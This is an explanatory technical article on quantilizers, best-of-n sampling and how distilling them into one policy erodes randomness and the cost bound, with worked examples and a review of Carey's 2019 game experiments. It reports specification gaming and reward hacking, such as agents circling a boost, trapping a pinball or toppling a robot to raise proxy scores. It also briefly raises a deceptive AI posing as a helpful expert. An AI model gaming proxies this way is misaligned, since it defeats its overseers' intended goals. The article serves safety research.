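# Loss of output randomness when selected samples are distilled into one policy

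## Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and distillation

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that must choose actions using an imperfect measure of their worth. It starts from a source of actions that people have reason to trust, such as a model of what a competent person would do. It ranks those actions by the imperfect measure and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2015 and published it in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

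The safety argument for the design depends on the random pick. To make each pick, the system has to draw and score many candidate actions. Training a second model to directly produce the kind of action that the selection would have returned avoids this computation. But the training can concentrate nearly all of the second model's probability on a few outputs, in which case much of the safety argument may no longer hold.

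### Maximizing a faulty score

Quantilizers address a familiar problem in machine learning: a score that is a decent guide to ordinary behavior can fail at the extremes, which is where a maximizer ends up. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a boat that races well ordinarily collects points, but Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes an agent that got its highest score by circling over a single boost and never finishing the race. Similarly, a creature that walks well covers ground, but simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

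A score that is accurate on average gives no protection against a maximizer. Let γ(a) be the probability that the **base distribution** γ, the trusted source of actions, gives to action a. Let U(a) be the **proxy score**, the imperfect measure the system uses to rank actions, and let c(a) be the **cost**, the harm in action a that the proxy score misses. The true worth of the action is U(a) − c(a). Suppose the average cost of an action drawn from γ is a small number k. An action that γ produces once in a billion draws can still have a cost of a billion times k, because it contributes only k to the average. If that action also has the highest proxy score, a maximizer always takes it.

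A **q-quantilizer** selects actions in order of proxy score, starting from the highest, until their total probability under γ reaches q. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. Every action above the cut-off has probability γ(a)/q, an action that straddles the cut-off has somewhat less, and everything below has none. With q = 0.1, the system draws from the top tenth of what the trusted source would do. With q = 1, it imitates the source, and as q nears zero, it approaches a maximizer confined to actions that the source might take.

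### The cost bound and the optimality theorem

No action is more than 1/q times as probable under the quantilizer, Q, as under the base distribution. If costs are never negative, the guarantee follows in two lines:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a)

= (1/q)·E_γ[c]

So the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the trusted base distribution picks a disastrous action once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer picks one at most once in ten thousand. The main attraction of the scheme is that nobody has to know which actions are disastrous.

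Taylor also proved that, among all policies that keep expected cost within 1/q times the base level for every non-negative cost function, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. If a policy assigns some action more probability than γ(a)/q, it exceeds the limit when that action carries all the cost. Any policy that stays within the limit must therefore assign each action at most γ(a)/q. Under that cap, the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get their maximum probability until the total reaches 1. Carey restates the result for an arbitrary policy, replacing q with the policy's effective q, the smallest ratio of base probability to policy probability.

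Both results depend on the base distribution being safe. The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's average cost, so a factor of 100 is tolerable if that average is negligible but not if it is substantial. If the average base cost is k, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is its expected proxy score minus k/q. Lowering q raises both the score and the penalty, so it helps only while the score rises faster than the penalty.

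The guarantee also depends on the condition that cost is never negative. A negative cost would be a hidden benefit, something good about an action that the proxy score leaves out. Carey shows that if hidden benefits are at most b, a guarantee still holds but is weaker by (1/q − 1)·b. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the base keeps a guarantee. The reason is that the base might look harmless on average only because rare, large benefits offset its harms, and a quantilizer may discard those benefits while keeping the harms. If harms are bounded but benefits are not, the best guarantee always comes from either plain maximizing or plain imitation, depending on the numbers, rather than from a policy in between.

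The bound also applies to only one decision at a time. With two decisions in a row, each with q = 1/8, a particular pair of actions may be 64 times as probable as under the base. If harms add up across decisions, the total stays within a factor of eight, but some harms come only from a combination of actions. For example, each trade a trading system makes could be harmless on its own, while another computer records the sequence as ones and zeros and eventually runs the file as a program. Quantilizing over whole plans instead of single steps restores the factor of eight, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

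### Best-of-n sampling

The LessWrong forum's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A closely related method, **best-of-n** sampling, is practical. It draws n outputs from a model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the method widely used. It needs only samples, so a company can apply it to a language model that it can access only through a restricted interface and cannot retrain. The score usually comes from a reward model (a second model trained to predict human preferences) or from a language model acting as judge.

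Best-of-n also caps the probability of each action. It can return an action a only if a appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n·γ(a), so a best-of-100 sampler satisfies the same cost bound as a 0.01-quantilizer. The quantilizer returns only actions from the top one per cent of the base distribution, while best-of-100 returns a lower-ranked action whenever all hundred draws miss the top one per cent, which happens about 37 per cent of the time. When best-of-100 does return an action from the top one per cent, it gives extra weight to the highest-scoring ones. *BOND* (Sessa et al., 2024) derives the exact probability of each best-of-n output. By the optimality theorem, the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as that of best-of-100 under the same cap. Its average pick is at the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution, compared with roughly the 99th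 for best-of-100.

Best-of-n sampling shows the danger that quantilizers were meant to limit. Schweisthal and colleagues used 512 stored answers from each of three language models to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and had a reward model choose among n answers. As n increased, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose to a peak and then fell. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes the mechanism as amplification, in which a scoring mistake that is rare under the base model becomes common among the selected outputs because selection keeps whatever scores well. A scoring error that is the same for every output does no such harm, since the outputs are still ranked correctly.

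### What the sampling costs, and why anyone would distil

The simplest way to run a quantilizer is to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, then draw from the base model until a sample reaches it. This takes 1/q draws per decision on average. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q amounts to log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so the best half is one bit and the best quarter is two. Each further bit doubles the expected number of draws, and even a million samples give only about 20 bits, compared with about 6.6 for a hundred.

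Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, made this the core of a sceptical assessment. The proposed base distribution is a language model trained on human writing and prompted to continue the plan of a good person attempting the task. Jermyn argued that quantilizing such a model gives a small gain for a lot of computation, which would probably do more good if used to train a bigger model for longer. Jermyn also doubted the safety case, because stronger selection is more likely to pick something the base distribution hardly ever produces, including, in the worst case, the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a helpful expert.

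One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of systems when the training distribution is in fact safe and a little filtering is enough, not to be safer than the generative model itself. The commenter took the concern about the computation required more seriously, but thought that training a student model on filtered data might avoid it, provided that someone had solved the safety problem. Another commenter objected that the guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action, though the derivation needs only a finite average cost under γ. But a single action with an extremely high hidden cost can make that average large without anyone noticing, and Jermyn's doubt that useful limits exist applies to the average too.

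Training a student on filtered data is a form of **distillation**, which means training one model to produce directly what a sampling-and-selection procedure would have returned. Suppose a system must make a million decisions with q = 0.01. Selection at every decision takes about a hundred million samples. If ten thousand selected examples are enough to train a student, collecting them takes about one million samples, and each decision afterwards takes one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning in general as a way to do the computation for inference during training instead of for every input.

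People who work with best-of-n reached the same conclusion for a different reason. *Faster WIND* (2024) distills best-of-n into a single model to avoid the compute needed to draw n samples per answer. Distillation can also save compute during training. The training method in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) needs n fresh samples from the current model for every update, so it replaces the best-of-n sampler with a distilled model to reduce the compute required.

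Another way to avoid repeated sampling is available when the training data already include scores, as records of people playing a video game do. A model can be trained to predict actions given the score they led to, then conditioned on a score in the top five per cent. This too moves the selection into training and relies on a single model to reproduce the distribution.

### Policies, entropy and the two divergences

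A **policy** is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in a given situation. A trained language model is a policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A quantilizer that draws a hundred fresh candidates gets its randomness from drawing them, but a distilled policy produces its output in one draw, so any randomness must come from its own output probabilities.

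The usual measure of how much randomness a distribution has is its **entropy**, which for a policy π is

H(π) = −Σ π(a)·log₂ π(a).

A policy's entropy is zero if it always gives the same output and three bits if it spreads its probability evenly over eight outputs.

Distillation also requires some measure of how far the policy π is from its target, the distribution p that the selection procedure would produce. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities and averages it. The average can run over either distribution:

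forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(a)·log₂(p(a)/π(a))

reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a)·log₂(π(a)/p(a))

**Forward KL** averages over the target's samples, so it is large when the policy rarely gives outputs that the target often gives. **Reverse KL** averages over the policy's samples, so it is large when the policy gives outputs that the target hardly ever gives, but it rises only a little when the policy stops giving some of the target's outputs. Ordinary imitation training reduces forward KL, because it raises the probability of each example in a data set drawn from the target p.

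Suppose a target distribution gives two good answers, A and B, equally often and a bad answer, C, 1% of the time. Suppose also that training can reach only two policies, one that spreads its probability evenly and one that nearly always answers A. Entropies and divergences are in bits.

| | A | B | C | Entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
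| Even policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.30 | 0.91 |

The even policy is much closer to the target by forward KL, which heavily penalizes the narrow policy for almost never giving B, an answer the target gives half the time. The narrow policy is closer by reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers. Its neglect of B hardly affects that average, while the even policy is penalized for giving the bad answer a third of the time. Minimizing reverse KL here would produce a policy that gives few bad answers but has lost most of the target's randomness. This concentration on one or a few outputs when the target has more is called **mode collapse**.

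Authors name the divergences differently. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* calls reverse KL "backward" and describes its effect as mode-seeking, while Wahi uses "forward" for a divergence averaged over the policy's samples. Checking which distribution the average is taken over is safer than relying on the label.

Both divergences are zero if and only if the policy equals the target. If the policy could match the target exactly, minimizing either divergence would therefore keep all of the target's randomness. The choice between them matters when the match is imperfect.

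## What the safety guarantee requires of a trained policy: a worked example

A trained policy rarely matches its target exactly, and some mismatches weaken the cost bound far more than others. Suppose, for example, that the base distribution has 10,000 equally likely actions, each with probability 0.0001. One action has a cost of 10,000 and the others have none, so the expected cost of the base distribution is 1.

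A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks evenly among the 100 actions with the highest proxy scores, so each has probability 0.01. If the costly action is among them, the expected cost is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, the most the cost bound allows. If it is not among them, the expected cost is zero. If distilling this quantilizer produces a policy that always takes the same one of the 100 actions, and that action is the costly one, the expected cost is 10,000.

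The gap grows as the base distribution spreads its probability over more actions. With a million equally likely actions, one of which has a cost of a million, the base distribution's expected cost is still 1 and the quantilizer's limit is still 100, but a policy fixed on one action could have a cost of a million. Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has probability zero under the base distribution, so a policy that always picks the same one has no limit on its cost.

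### Effective q

In symbols, the **effective q** of a policy π is

q_eff = min γ(a)/π(a), over all actions a with π(a) > 0

For the exact quantilizer in the example, this is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. For the policy fixed on one action, it is 0.0001/1 = 0.0001. Dividing the base cost of 1 by these ratios gives the limits of 100 and 10,000.

The safety guarantee depends on the smallest ratio because the action with that ratio may have all the hidden cost, as in the proof of the optimality theorem. In that case, if the base distribution's expected cost is k, the action costs k/γ(a), and the policy's expected cost is k·π(a)/γ(a), or k/q_eff.

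If a policy ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, its effective q is zero and the guarantee disappears. Neural networks come close to this because they usually give every output at least a tiny probability. If a distilled policy produces some output once in a billion draws and the base model produces it once in a trillion, that output alone lowers the effective q to 0.001. A developer could ignore such outputs only by assuming that no action has a cost above some maximum C, in which case outputs with a total probability of δ add at most δ·C to the expected cost.

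A developer who can inspect a language model's probabilities can compute γ(a)/π(a) for any output. The developer can then estimate effective q by drawing many outputs from the policy and taking the smallest ratio, but this estimate is optimistic because the sample misses rare outputs. Training a policy to reach a chosen effective q is harder. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

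The result also depends on the base distribution the developer has in mind. In a forum post, Carey treats a language model itself as a quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the chance that a person would have written the prompt. That chance is usually tiny, so the guarantee relative to human writing in general is very weak, even before anyone selects among the answers. The 10,000-action example avoids this problem because its base distribution is what the trusted source would do in that situation.

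### Why entropy and average KL do not measure safety

Developers seldom track effective q. They are more familiar with the reverse KL from the policy to the base, KL(π‖γ). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat models, usually penalizes this divergence. The figures below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The exact quantilizer makes each of its 100 actions 100 times as likely as under the base, so its KL is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Suppose that distillation gets this almost right. The trained policy follows the quantilizer 95% of the time, but in the other 5% it always takes one favorite action from the top 100. The favorite now has probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595, and the other 99 actions have 0.0095 each. The divergence is

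KL = 0.0595·ln 595 + 0.9405·ln 95 = 4.66 nats.

It has risen by about 1%. But if the favorite is the costly action, the expected cost has risen from 100 to 595.

The table compares this policy with several others. The last column gives each policy's expected cost if the costly action is the one it favors most relative to the base.

| Policy | Entropy (nats) | KL to base (nats) | Effective q | Worst-case cost |
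|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 9.21 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, with 1% moved to one action | 9.17 | 0.04 | 0.0099 | 101 |
| Exact 0.01-quantilizer | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, with 5% moved to one action | 4.55 | 4.66 | 0.0017 | 595 |
| 10% on one action, the rest spread evenly over 117 others | 4.61 | 4.60 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Always the same action | 0 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

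The policy that puts 10% of its probability on one action has slightly more entropy than the quantilizer and a slightly lower KL, but its worst-case cost is ten times as high. The base distribution with 1% of its probability moved to one action has less than a hundredth of the quantilizer's KL and about the same worst-case cost.

KL averages the logarithm of π(a)/γ(a), while the cost bound depends on the largest value of that ratio. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so ln(1/q_eff) is at least as large as the KL. Effective q must therefore be low when the KL is high, but it can also be low when the KL is low. Entropy is even less informative, because its formula leaves out the base distribution. If a trusted source takes one action 90% of the time, a perfect imitator has low entropy and an effective q of 1.

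*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a general formula for this kind of shift. When a policy moves a small share α of its probability onto one output x, and α is much larger than the base probability γ(x), the KL is roughly α·ln(α/γ(x)). The worst-case cost grows in proportion to α/γ(x), but the KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by α. The paper calculates the KL for a policy that follows the chat model Llama 2 99% of the time and otherwise outputs a bizarre string that an automated search found to score highly. Llama 2 gives that string a probability of about e^−1340, so the KL is 13.35 nats. That is about 360 times the KL of moving 1% onto one of the 10,000 actions in the example, but the worst-case cost is larger by a factor with more than 500 digits.

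Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL also limits expected cost if the cost is light-tailed under the base distribution, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare. If the cost is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are less rare than that, its expected value can be arbitrarily large even when the KL is arbitrarily close to zero. The quantilizer's bound requires no assumption about tails. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors of those reward models were light-tailed too, but it is weaker evidence about harms that no reward model measures.

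A developer might instead use a still weaker method, rewarding each action for its proxy score plus a bonus for being likely under the base. Carey observes in the forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) that agents of this type tend to settle on one fixed action. Each action has a single total reward, so always taking the action with the highest total maximizes the average. A KL penalty also includes the policy's entropy, so concentrating on one action raises the penalty. This keeps some randomness in the best policy but doesn't set any particular limit on 1/q_eff.

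### Random collapse and score-directed collapse

In the example, a policy that always takes the same action has an effective q of 0.0001, whichever action it takes. The expected cost also depends on how the policy came to take that action.

Suppose training settles on one member of the top 100, each being equally likely. Sampling noise can have this effect when a model trains repeatedly on small batches of its own outputs. Before training, the costly action has at most a 1% chance of becoming the fixed choice, so the expected cost of a decision is still at most 100. After training, the policy repeats the same choice, so it costs either nothing or 10,000 on every decision.

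If the costly action is among the top 100, the exact quantilizer takes it about ten times in 1,000 decisions and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of never taking it. The collapsed policy has a 99% chance of never taking it and a 1% chance of taking it every time. If costs add up across decisions, the expected total is 100,000 in both cases, so someone who cares only about that total has no reason to prefer the quantilizer. A company that runs a thousand copies of the policy might well prefer it, because if one copy of the collapsed policy took the costly action, they all would.

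*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, acknowledges that quantilizers are weak over repeated decisions. Random collapse makes this weakness worse. Under the base distribution, the chance of taking one particular action twice in a row is one in 100 million. If the action is in the top 100, independent quantilization makes that pair 10,000 times as likely. Random collapse makes it a million times as likely, judged before training, because the second choice always copies the first. The single-decision figure therefore greatly understates the danger if the harm comes from repeating an action, such as selling the same stock every minute.

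Suppose instead that training always settles on the highest-scoring action. The outcome of training is then no longer random, so if the top-scoring action is the costly one, the expected cost is 10,000 both before and after training. The bound of 100 no longer holds, and the policy simply maximizes the score over the actions that the base distribution might take.

Between these cases, training may favor some of the top 100 for traits that have little to do with score, such as brevity. The limit on expected cost before training then depends on the chance that each action becomes the fixed choice. If one action has a 20% chance, the limit is 2,000. Training several times with different random seeds gives some indication of whether training favors certain actions. If the collapse were purely random, two runs would settle on the same action only 1% of the time, so repeated agreement would show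 that the collapse is not purely random.

All these limits are for the worst possible placement of the cost. If the costly action were equally likely to be any of the 10,000, every fixed policy would have an expected cost of 1, no more than the base distribution, and score-directed collapse would do no harm on average. Randomness is useful when high scores and hidden costs may go together. In the example, the fixed top-scoring action has an expected cost above the quantilizer's limit of 100 if the chance that it is the costly one exceeds 1%. A designer who knew exactly how hidden costs vary with the score would not need randomness, and could calculate the best action and take it every time.

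### The argument that limited selection is enough

Some critics doubt that the protection comes from randomness. They argue that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that has only log₂(1/q) bits (6.6 in the example) to specify its choice, give or take a small constant.

Given a fixed, numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, a maximizer can specify an action from the top 1% by its position in the list. Such an action usually appears within the first few hundred draws, so giving its position takes about seven bits or slightly more. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random bit strings, an action that takes n bits to specify turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. A quantilizer with q a little below that frequency must therefore do at least as well as that action.

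In one example, people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed about half the time, and a model learns to imitate them. A 0.25-quantilizer over this model is equivalent to giving a powerful AI only two bits of influence over the imitator's random seed. If the robot is safe because that influence is so small, it doesn't seem to matter whether the AI uses its two bits randomly.

In the 10,000-action example, the quantilizer stays within 6.6 bits of selection because it does not use the score to choose among its top 100 actions. Score-directed collapse, in which the policy always takes the highest-scoring action, doubles this to log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Each extra bit doubles the possible harm, so the extra 6.6 bits multiply it by 100. A critic who relies on the bit limit should therefore object to this collapse for the same reason as someone who relies on randomness.

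The critics are right that a deterministic system can sometimes keep the protection. Suppose a developer draws 100 actions at random from the base distribution once, keeps the list, and always takes the highest-scoring action on it. The system's choice never varies and takes at most 6.6 bits to specify. The costly action has at most a 1% chance of being on the list, so before the draw the expected cost is at most 100. Random collapse leaves the same protection and has the same weakness, which is that every decision repeats one draw. The protection comes from drawing the list at random, and it disappears if someone tries many lists and keeps the one whose best action scores highest.

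Randomness is also unnecessary when the base distribution has few actions. With 100 equally likely actions, the exact 0.01-quantilizer always takes the top one, and its cost is still at most 100 times the base distribution's expected cost. The quantilizer needs to spread probability over several actions only when the best actions each have a base probability below q.

### How much randomness an accurate predictor leaves

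This condition may fail for the most commonly proposed base distribution, a model of what a person would do. A very accurate predictor might be nearly certain of the person's next action. A less accurate one would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the predictor's shortcomings rather than anything about the person. Either way, the base distribution might have little worthwhile randomness for distillation to remove.

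Whether this matters depends on how much probability the predictor gives to actions other than the most likely one, compared with q. Suppose it gives one action, X, a probability of 99.99%. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise the total probability of all other actions from 0.01% to at most 1%. A policy that always does X has an effective q of 0.9999, so its collapse is harmless, but quantilizing has also achieved very little. Suppose instead that the predictor gives X 99% and spreads the last 1% over actions that all score higher. The quantilizer then draws every action from that 1%, so its safety depends on what those actions are.

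They may be things the person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and favors simple ones. Each hypothesis has a rival that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs and then predicts that the person will pursue maximum reward. Data from before the event fit both equally well. If the rival's program is only Δ bits longer, the rival keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. An optimizer can then concentrate on the behavior that the rival predicts with only a small increase in KL, and more training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, a language model, and found that the agent exploited the fact that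 the model seldom gives simple behaviors very low probability. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

A quantilizer that keeps all its randomness therefore limits harm only relative to the imitator, not the person being imitated. If the imitator gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.0001 and the person would never take it, an exact 0.01-quantilizer may take it 1% of the time. Its effective q is 0.01 relative to the imitator but zero relative to the person. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version requires too much computation.

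One reply to the predictor objection is that a person could easily have acted differently. Many plans go untried because they never came to mind, not because the person judged them bad. A designer could therefore vary the starting conditions, by reordering a list of options or supposing that the person had just thought of some random word, and use the spread of predicted actions as the base. This would sometimes make decisions worse, as when the designer varies a decision about wearing a jacket by changing the imagined temperature of the room.

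Evidence about human behavior partly supports this reply. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) note that people behave far more noisily than would be optimal in many tasks, so a predictor without access to the state of a person's brain should remain uncertain. They also note that people who try to act randomly are typically too predictable. Asking demonstrators to vary their choices would therefore be a poor way to supply the randomness. Rolling a die would work better, but only for choosing among options that someone has already listed.

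Long outputs add another source of variety. If a model gives the most likely word a 95% probability at each of 200 steps, the most likely complete passage has a probability of only about 1 in 28,500. Much of this variety may be in wording alone, and losing it may do no harm. Suppose the top 100 actions in the example are 100 wordings of one plan, all with the same cost. The base distribution follows the plan 1% of the time, while the exact quantilizer and a policy fixed on one wording both follow it every time, so both have an effective q of 0.01 when measured over plans. If the 100 actions are instead ten plans with ten wordings each, the quantilizer still has an effective q of 0.01, but a policy fixed on one plan has an effective q of 0.001, and the limit on its cost is 1,000.

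Counting plans this way requires knowing which outputs have the same hidden cost, and similar outputs may not. For example, one program may delete the user's files while another that differs by a single character does not.

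## Game-playing quantilizers trained by imitation (Carey, 2019)

Carey's 2019 paper extends the quantilizer theorems and describes an early attempt to train a neural network to act as a quantilizer. The agents play three simple computer games in which the proxy score differs from the true score, so an agent can do well on one score and badly on the other.

### Copying the best episodes

Carey started with recordings of people playing, divided into episodes (complete attempts at a game). For each value of q, Carey ranked the episodes by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network on them to predict the player's move from the state of the game, a method called behavioral cloning. The network with q = 1 imitates all the episodes and serves as a comparison. The other comparison agents learned by trial and error to raise the proxy score, using three standard reinforcement learning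 algorithms, SARSA, PPO and Rainbow.

| Game | Proxy score | True score | Human episodes | Trial-and-error agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each time step | Minus one point per time step | 901 | SARSA |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the episode plus distance covered | 3,835 | PPO |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | 380 | Rainbow |

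In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line on the right. The SARSA agent stayed on the right-hand hill, collecting proxy reward, and did not finish. In Hopper, the PPO agent made a simulated one-legged robot lean forward until it fell over. In the pinball game, the Rainbow agent trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

The paper contains two inconsistencies. Carey recorded 1,462 of the Hopper episodes and a student volunteer recorded 2,273, which adds up to 3,735, but the paper gives the total as 3,835. Carey's description of the method also puts q between 0.125 and 0.5, while the figure plots 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The figure is probably right, because the discussion of the results mentions q = 0.01. With q = 0.01, the network learns from about 38 episodes of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball.

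The method is still in use. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) tests it under the name filtered behavior cloning, without mentioning a safety guarantee.

### Results

The quantilizers had a higher true score than the trial-and-error agent in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did only a little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. If imitation counts as a baseline, the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is true of only one game.

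The results also don't match the theory. The cost bound holds only if the proxy score never leaves out a benefit, and only Video Pinball meets that condition, because its hidden term is always a penalty. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. Carey attributes this to the fact that players who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so the selected episodes were better ones to copy. This explanation supports filtering the data but doesn't involve randomness.

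In Mountain Car and Hopper, the trained agents' proxy scores rose as q fell, as expected. The Video Pinball scores showed no clear trend. Lowering q can't reduce an exact quantilizer's average proxy score, so the Video Pinball networks probably did not reproduce the selection very well. This is not surprising, since the networks had four to 190 episodes to learn from and there were five training runs for each value of q.

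### Averaged movements in Hopper

A Hopper player could push each of the robot's three joints one way, the other way or not at all (+1, −1 or 0), which gives 27 possible moves. Carey trained a separate network for each joint to predict the player's push. When the trained agent played, it applied the probability-weighted average of the possible pushes instead of sampling one. If a network gave +1 a 70% probability and 0 a 30% probability, the agent pushed that joint with a force of 0.7 every time it reached that state. Players could not produce that force with the keys. If the network gave +1 and −1 a 50% probability each, the agent applied no force to the joint.

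Behavioral cloning normally minimizes forward KL, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, so it tends to keep the players' variety. The averaging, not training, removed the randomness from both the imitation agent and the quantilizers. The Hopper results therefore compare deterministic agents, and the advantage of q = 0.01 cannot come from random choice.

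A push of 0.7 has zero probability under the players' distribution, so the agent's effective q is zero. Taylor's optimality theorem, which Carey restates, implies that the agent's performance has no guaranteed minimum, as with any fixed choice from a continuous range. The theorem concerns the worst possible placement of the hidden cost, but in Hopper a push of 0.7 is probably about as safe as a push of 1. Averaging is more dangerous when two good actions lie on either side of a bad one. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in quite different positions. Halfway between those positions, the arm may not reach the point.

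Drawing each joint's push at random would have restored some randomness, but not the players' distribution over moves. Suppose that in some state players push all three joints forward half the time and all three backward half the time. Three networks that draw separately would produce one of these two moves only a quarter of the time, and otherwise a mixed move that no player made. Because of these mixed moves, the agent's effective q is still zero, even though its choice has three bits of entropy and the players' has one. A single network that predicts a probability for each of the 27 combinations would avoid this.

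Games with truly continuous controls need a network that can generate varied actions, and such networks can lose variety in their own ways. Some use a hidden random code to select an action. Datres and colleagues prove that to reproduce K equally common types of action without error, the code must carry at least log K nats of information about the action, and that a common training penalty removes more of this information as its weight grows. Other networks transform random noise directly into actions, but a transformation that is too smooth can't give much probability to many widely separated actions.

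Carey acknowledges that the trained agents only approximate the quantilizer and may do worse than its guarantee, but did not measure their entropy or compare their action probabilities with the players'. Carey also does not say how the networks chose moves in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. They may have drawn moves at random, which would keep the predicted randomness, or always taken the most likely one. The scores don't show which method was used, because a deterministic agent can also score well. Datres and colleagues found few situations with several distinct good actions in standard robot simulations, and deterministic networks remained competitive there.

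### Selecting episodes and copying steps

Carey's procedure selects whole episodes, but the network learns single moves. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes this kind of training in general, counting an episode as a success if it meets some criterion, such as a score in the top fraction q. Let w(s) be the chance that a player in state s goes on to succeed, and let w(s, a) be the chance after the player takes action a there. A network that copies the successful episodes perfectly has

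π(a|s) / γ(a|s) = w(s, a) / w(s).

In a game with no chance events, taking action a in one state leads to a definite next state, so w(s, a) equals w of that next state. Multiplying the ratios along a successful episode of T steps then gives

w(s₂)/w(s₁) × w(s₃)/w(s₂) × … × 1/w(s_T) = 1/w(s₁).

If every episode starts in the same state, w(s₁) = q and the product is 1/q. A policy that copied each step perfectly would then reproduce the quantilizer over whole episodes, and the cost bound would still hold.

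This result fails when the game includes chance events. A network can copy the moves in successful episodes but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". Suppose that players open with a rare move, A, one time in ten, and that every other opening fails. A coin toss follows A. Players succeed on heads, but on tails they succeed only if they then play another rare move, C, which they do one time in ten. Successful episodes are then 5.5% of the total, so the cost bound should allow a factor of about 18. But the trained policy always plays A, and always plays C after tails. The sequence A, tails, C therefore occurs in half of the policy's episodes, compared with 0.5% of the players', a 100-fold increase. If that sequence causes all the harm, the policy exceeds the bound more than fivefold, even with no copying errors.

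In Mountain Car, luck comes from the car's varying starting position. The result also requires the state to include everything relevant that has happened so far. In Hopper, whether an episode is in the top fraction depends on the robot's average lean since the start, which can't be determined from its current posture. The Hopper episodes also came from two players. Russo notes that when several policies produced the data, the state may need to contain the full history. Otherwise the network blends the players' habits and may start an episode like one player and continue it like the other.

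Copying errors add to the problem. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out small disturbances. Imitators whose randomness varies strongly with the state can avoid this growth, so making Hopper's agent deterministic may also have reduced its accuracy.

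### Repeated decisions

The factor of 1/q applies to each move, so if an agent quantilizes T moves separately, a particular sequence can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.5 and 100 moves, this limit is about 10³⁰. To keep the factor for the whole sequence down to 100, each move could be at most 4.7% more likely than under the base distribution, which is nearly plain imitation.

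Always taking the most likely move has a similar effect, even when the network imitates the players perfectly. If that move has a 60% probability at each of 100 steps, the resulting sequence is about 10²² times as likely as under the base. The cost bound therefore no longer rules out a harmful sequence, although most such sequences are harmless because they are ordinary play without the variation.

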